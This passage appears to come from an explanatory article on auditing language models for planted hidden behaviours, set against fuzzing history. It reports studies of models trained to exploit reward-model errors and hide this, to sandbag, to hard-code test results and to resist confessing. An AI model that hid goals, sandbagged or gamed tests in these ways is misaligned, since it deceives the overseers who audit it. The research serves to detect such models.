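Driller also had 64 processor cores for solving, which the test of AFL alone left unused. The extra cores probably don't explain the gain, because sharing them among the 41 programs where AFL got stuck would have added fewer than two cores to the four that each program already had. The solver produced nothing new for 28 of those 41 programs, which is a bigger limitation. Modern fuzzers also depend less on a solver, since AFL++ can copy a number like 13980 straight from the comparison.

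Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, thought the approach was viable but had a reservation about the test programs DARPA had commissioned for the contest. He argued in the mailing-list thread *'Driller' tool uses AFL* (Eißfeldt, 2016) that finding new bugs in real, well-fuzzed code is stronger evidence for any tool.

Later hybrids reduced the work that solving requires. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that QSYM made concolic execution nearly as fast as plain fuzzing on many programs by running the program's own instructions instead of translating them first. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a system that handles several programming languages. Each language has its own component for running programs, but all share one solver, so improving the solver helps with every language.

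The newest hybrids add language models. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026) uses one to choose promising paths and help with constraint solving. On synthetic programs and financial software, the method covered more branches than ordinary concolic testing, random testing or genetic algorithms. *Symbolon* (2026) cites two more, *Cottontail* and *Agentic Concolic Execution*, from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

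### The tools behind manual work

Even analysts who work by hand rely on a lot of automation. Magin, who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering, thought Nanda and Yona had overlooked this in their conversation. Magin commented that much of modern reverse engineering is feasible only because of tools built over a few decades.

When an analyst opens a binary in IDA, Ghidra or Binary Ninja, the standard tools for this work, the tool first runs an automatic analysis, which can take hours on a large binary. The analysis maps which pieces of code can follow which, tracks how data moves between them, and decompiles the binary. Another step is recognising when a confusing stretch of instructions is only a standard operation, such as copying a piece of text. The analyst can then concentrate on the unusual parts and still look at the original instructions when necessary.

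Interpretability researchers have much less of this. Magin also expects networks to be harder to simplify, because a compiler usually keeps one copy of a function and calls it from many places, while a network may implement the same operation separately in many places. A method that works for an expert may therefore be of little use to an investigator who receives only its raw output.

### The 2025 auditing game

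Auditing games, such as Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest, test whether investigators can find a flaw that another team planted in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden aim. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors made by reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and keep quiet about it. The model then exploited the other five as well, so it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general.

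Four teams investigated the model without knowing about its hidden aim. The three with access to the training data found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, prompt attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to investigator agents, which are language models with tools for chatting, searching the data and reading activations. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often kept pursuing its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on other models. A different agent held hundreds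 of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many models instead of one. It contains 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training some copies on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

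Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations on about 9%. Each model therefore also received one of two kinds of training against confessing. The milder kind trained it to imitate evasive answers. The stronger kind, called KTO, also penalised confessions and cut the rates to about 2% and 1%. Planting each of 14 behaviours in two ways, and concealing each in two ways, produced 56 models.

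The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs for each pairing of target model and configuration, there were 11,648 investigations.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
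|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the target's reply. A scaffolded tool uses another model to generate many varied prompts, run them all, and give the investigator the results.

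These averages combine very different results for different models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger kind. The overall average of 58.0% therefore implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. Continuing raw text closely resembles how the document-trained models were trained, so the tool may work partly by getting them to reproduce their training documents. This would also fit the 2025 game, where the teams with the training data won.

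The five tools that read or change activations helped on only one of the four groups of models, the document-trained models with milder concealment training. Their average success rate there was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering, which adds a direction meant to make the model more honest, scored 11 points below chat in this group, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On demonstration-trained models with the same concealment training, the five tools made almost no difference. With the stronger concealment training, they were 3.5 points worse than chat on document-trained models and 3.8 points worse on demonstration-trained models.

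The demonstration-trained models with stronger concealment training were the hardest group. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Some tools revealed the planted behaviour but didn't help the investigator find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

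Investigators often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it could prefill the model's reply, it often used words that the model would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding avoids both problems by choosing the prompts for the investigator.

A tool can also distract the investigator. Honesty steering often made models produce false confessions, and the investigator followed these false leads. Investigators that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions. They found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60. An auditor could avoid this trade-off by running investigations with and without the summaries and pooling the guesses, but would then have more guesses to check.

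Finally, the investigator may see the evidence and misunderstand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The investigator was shown sparse autoencoder features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it kept asking general questions about coding. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model growing more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, but the investigator called it sycophancy.

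A tool works best when its output suggests a specific next question. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. With a sparse autoencoder that showed features about AI governance, the investigator asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. For a model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that use activations helped. Scaffolded user sampling helped because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

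These results support Magin's argument about tooling. Text completion gives the same kind of access with and without scaffolding, but only the scaffolded version did better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the output of sparse autoencoders and activation oracles in several stages before an agent could use it.

### Better results from looking inside

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the 2025 auditing game with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden aim. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. To win, it had to find the target's habits and also establish that the target knew they exploited documented errors in reward models.

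Anthropic reports that investigators without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found mentions of known reward model biases. The NLA's training data didn't include the invented documents, but its starting weights came from the target, so it had indirectly learned about them.

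NLAs did not help investigators find significantly more of the habits. They also did not help when investigators could search only the early training data, where a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. Investigators who could search all the training data did worse than those limited to the early data, because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and mostly searched there.

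In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined questioning a model with modifying it. They planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its behaviour. Anyone can then add the adapter to a new model based on Llama 3.3 70B and ask that model what it has learned.

On AuditBench, investigators with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so it may be about as good as the adapter. On a copy of the model from the 2025 game, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 habits but never the aim behind them, which NLAs helped with. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers from two of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models suggested that the models were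 hiding abilities. The rate was 15.8% for AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging, so one such answer is weak evidence of sandbagging.

### Does prompting beat looking inside?

AuditBench's overall results suggest that investigators should prompt a model rather than work with its activations. However, the benchmark may favour prompting, because it used a weak investigator and planted behaviours that often show up in ordinary replies.

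The investigator's weakness probably explains part of the result. A stronger model might have recognised the programming clue. But Karvonen and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict the effects of prompt edits, and found that such tools didn't help. The behaviours in that test were also not planted. However, most were simple and already visible in the transcript, so the tools could add less than in the search for a hidden aim.

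Planted behaviours can also make interpretability methods seem better than they are, because narrow training on one behaviour tends to leave traces in the activations that are unusually easy to read. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted behaviours in 61 small models using seven techniques. How well interpretability methods worked depended strongly on the planting technique, even after allowing for how strongly the models showed the behaviour. When they mixed the planted data into a model's normal later training, which is more realistic, the behaviour was often harder to find with these methods.

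Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that realism can also have the opposite effect. They retrained 80 models that had planted decision rules, using a method that did less damage to the models' general abilities. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most.

Wang and colleagues also audited 163 medical models with planted biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. All three activation-based tools helped with racial bias, but steering made the results worse for age bias. Among models with a racial bias, those with better medical knowledge showed more of the bias internally, while among models with a gender bias, those with better general chat ability showed less. These are correlations, but they make it hard to claim that one kind of tool always works better on planted behaviours.

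Prompting is therefore the better place to start when investigating what a model does. It takes few resources, did best on AuditBench, and produces replies that anyone can check. Examining a model's internals is more promising for finding what several behaviours have in common, or for finding something hidden in the model that rarely affects its replies. The best evidence for this comes from one model, and investigators usually failed even on that one.

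### One investigation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to use a modified version of an open language model to review code from its suppliers. It has the weights and the original model, and wants to know whether the modification added anything harmful. As with Driller, it makes sense to start with the methods that need the least compute and move to more demanding ones when those stop producing anything new.

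1. **Ask for the training data.** If it is available, search the early and late stages separately, since investigators in the auditing game often looked in the wrong one. If the supplier refuses, go on to the next step.

2. **Prompt widely.** Run several investigators independently, with realistic code reviews and scaffolded prompts, and give the original model the same prompts for comparison. Keep a list of the kinds of odd behaviour. If three kinds have each appeared exactly once in 3,000 similar conversations, the Good–Turing estimate gives the next conversation about a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a new kind. At that point it is usually time to switch methods.

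3. **Test each lead by changing one thing.** Say the model overlooks an obvious flaw in a file from a supplier called Norvane. Run the review 30 times with the name and 30 times with a different one. If the model misses the flaw 24 times with "Norvane" and twice without it, the name matters. If the numbers are about equal, drop the lead. A company that only has to decide whether to use the model can stop after a clear positive result and reject it.

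4. **Look inside to find out how far the problem extends.** The two versions of the prompt are a good pair for activation patching. If descriptions of the activations mention a trusted partner, test whether other names presented as trusted partners have the same effect. Stop when the explanation correctly predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts. Look for another explanation if patching random components works just as well.

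5. **If prompting finds nothing, use the internal tools to generate leads.** Read activations on general prompts, try steering and noise, and use an introspection adapter if one exists for the original model. Test every lead as in step 3, because a confession under steering may be false. Stop when the tools keep suggesting leads that have already failed.

6. **Test the audit before trusting a negative result.** Plant known behaviours in other copies of the model, using several training methods, and check how many the investigators find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did this for Anthropic's own audit. A person working with an investigator agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models, although the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

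The detection rate determines how much a negative result should reassure the company. Suppose the company puts the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour at 10% before the audit, and the audit raises no false alarms. If the audit finds 58% of such behaviours, as the best tool did on AuditBench, a negative result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds only 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest group, the chance is still about 8%. In that case, having a person approve the model's reviews would be better than repeating the same audit.
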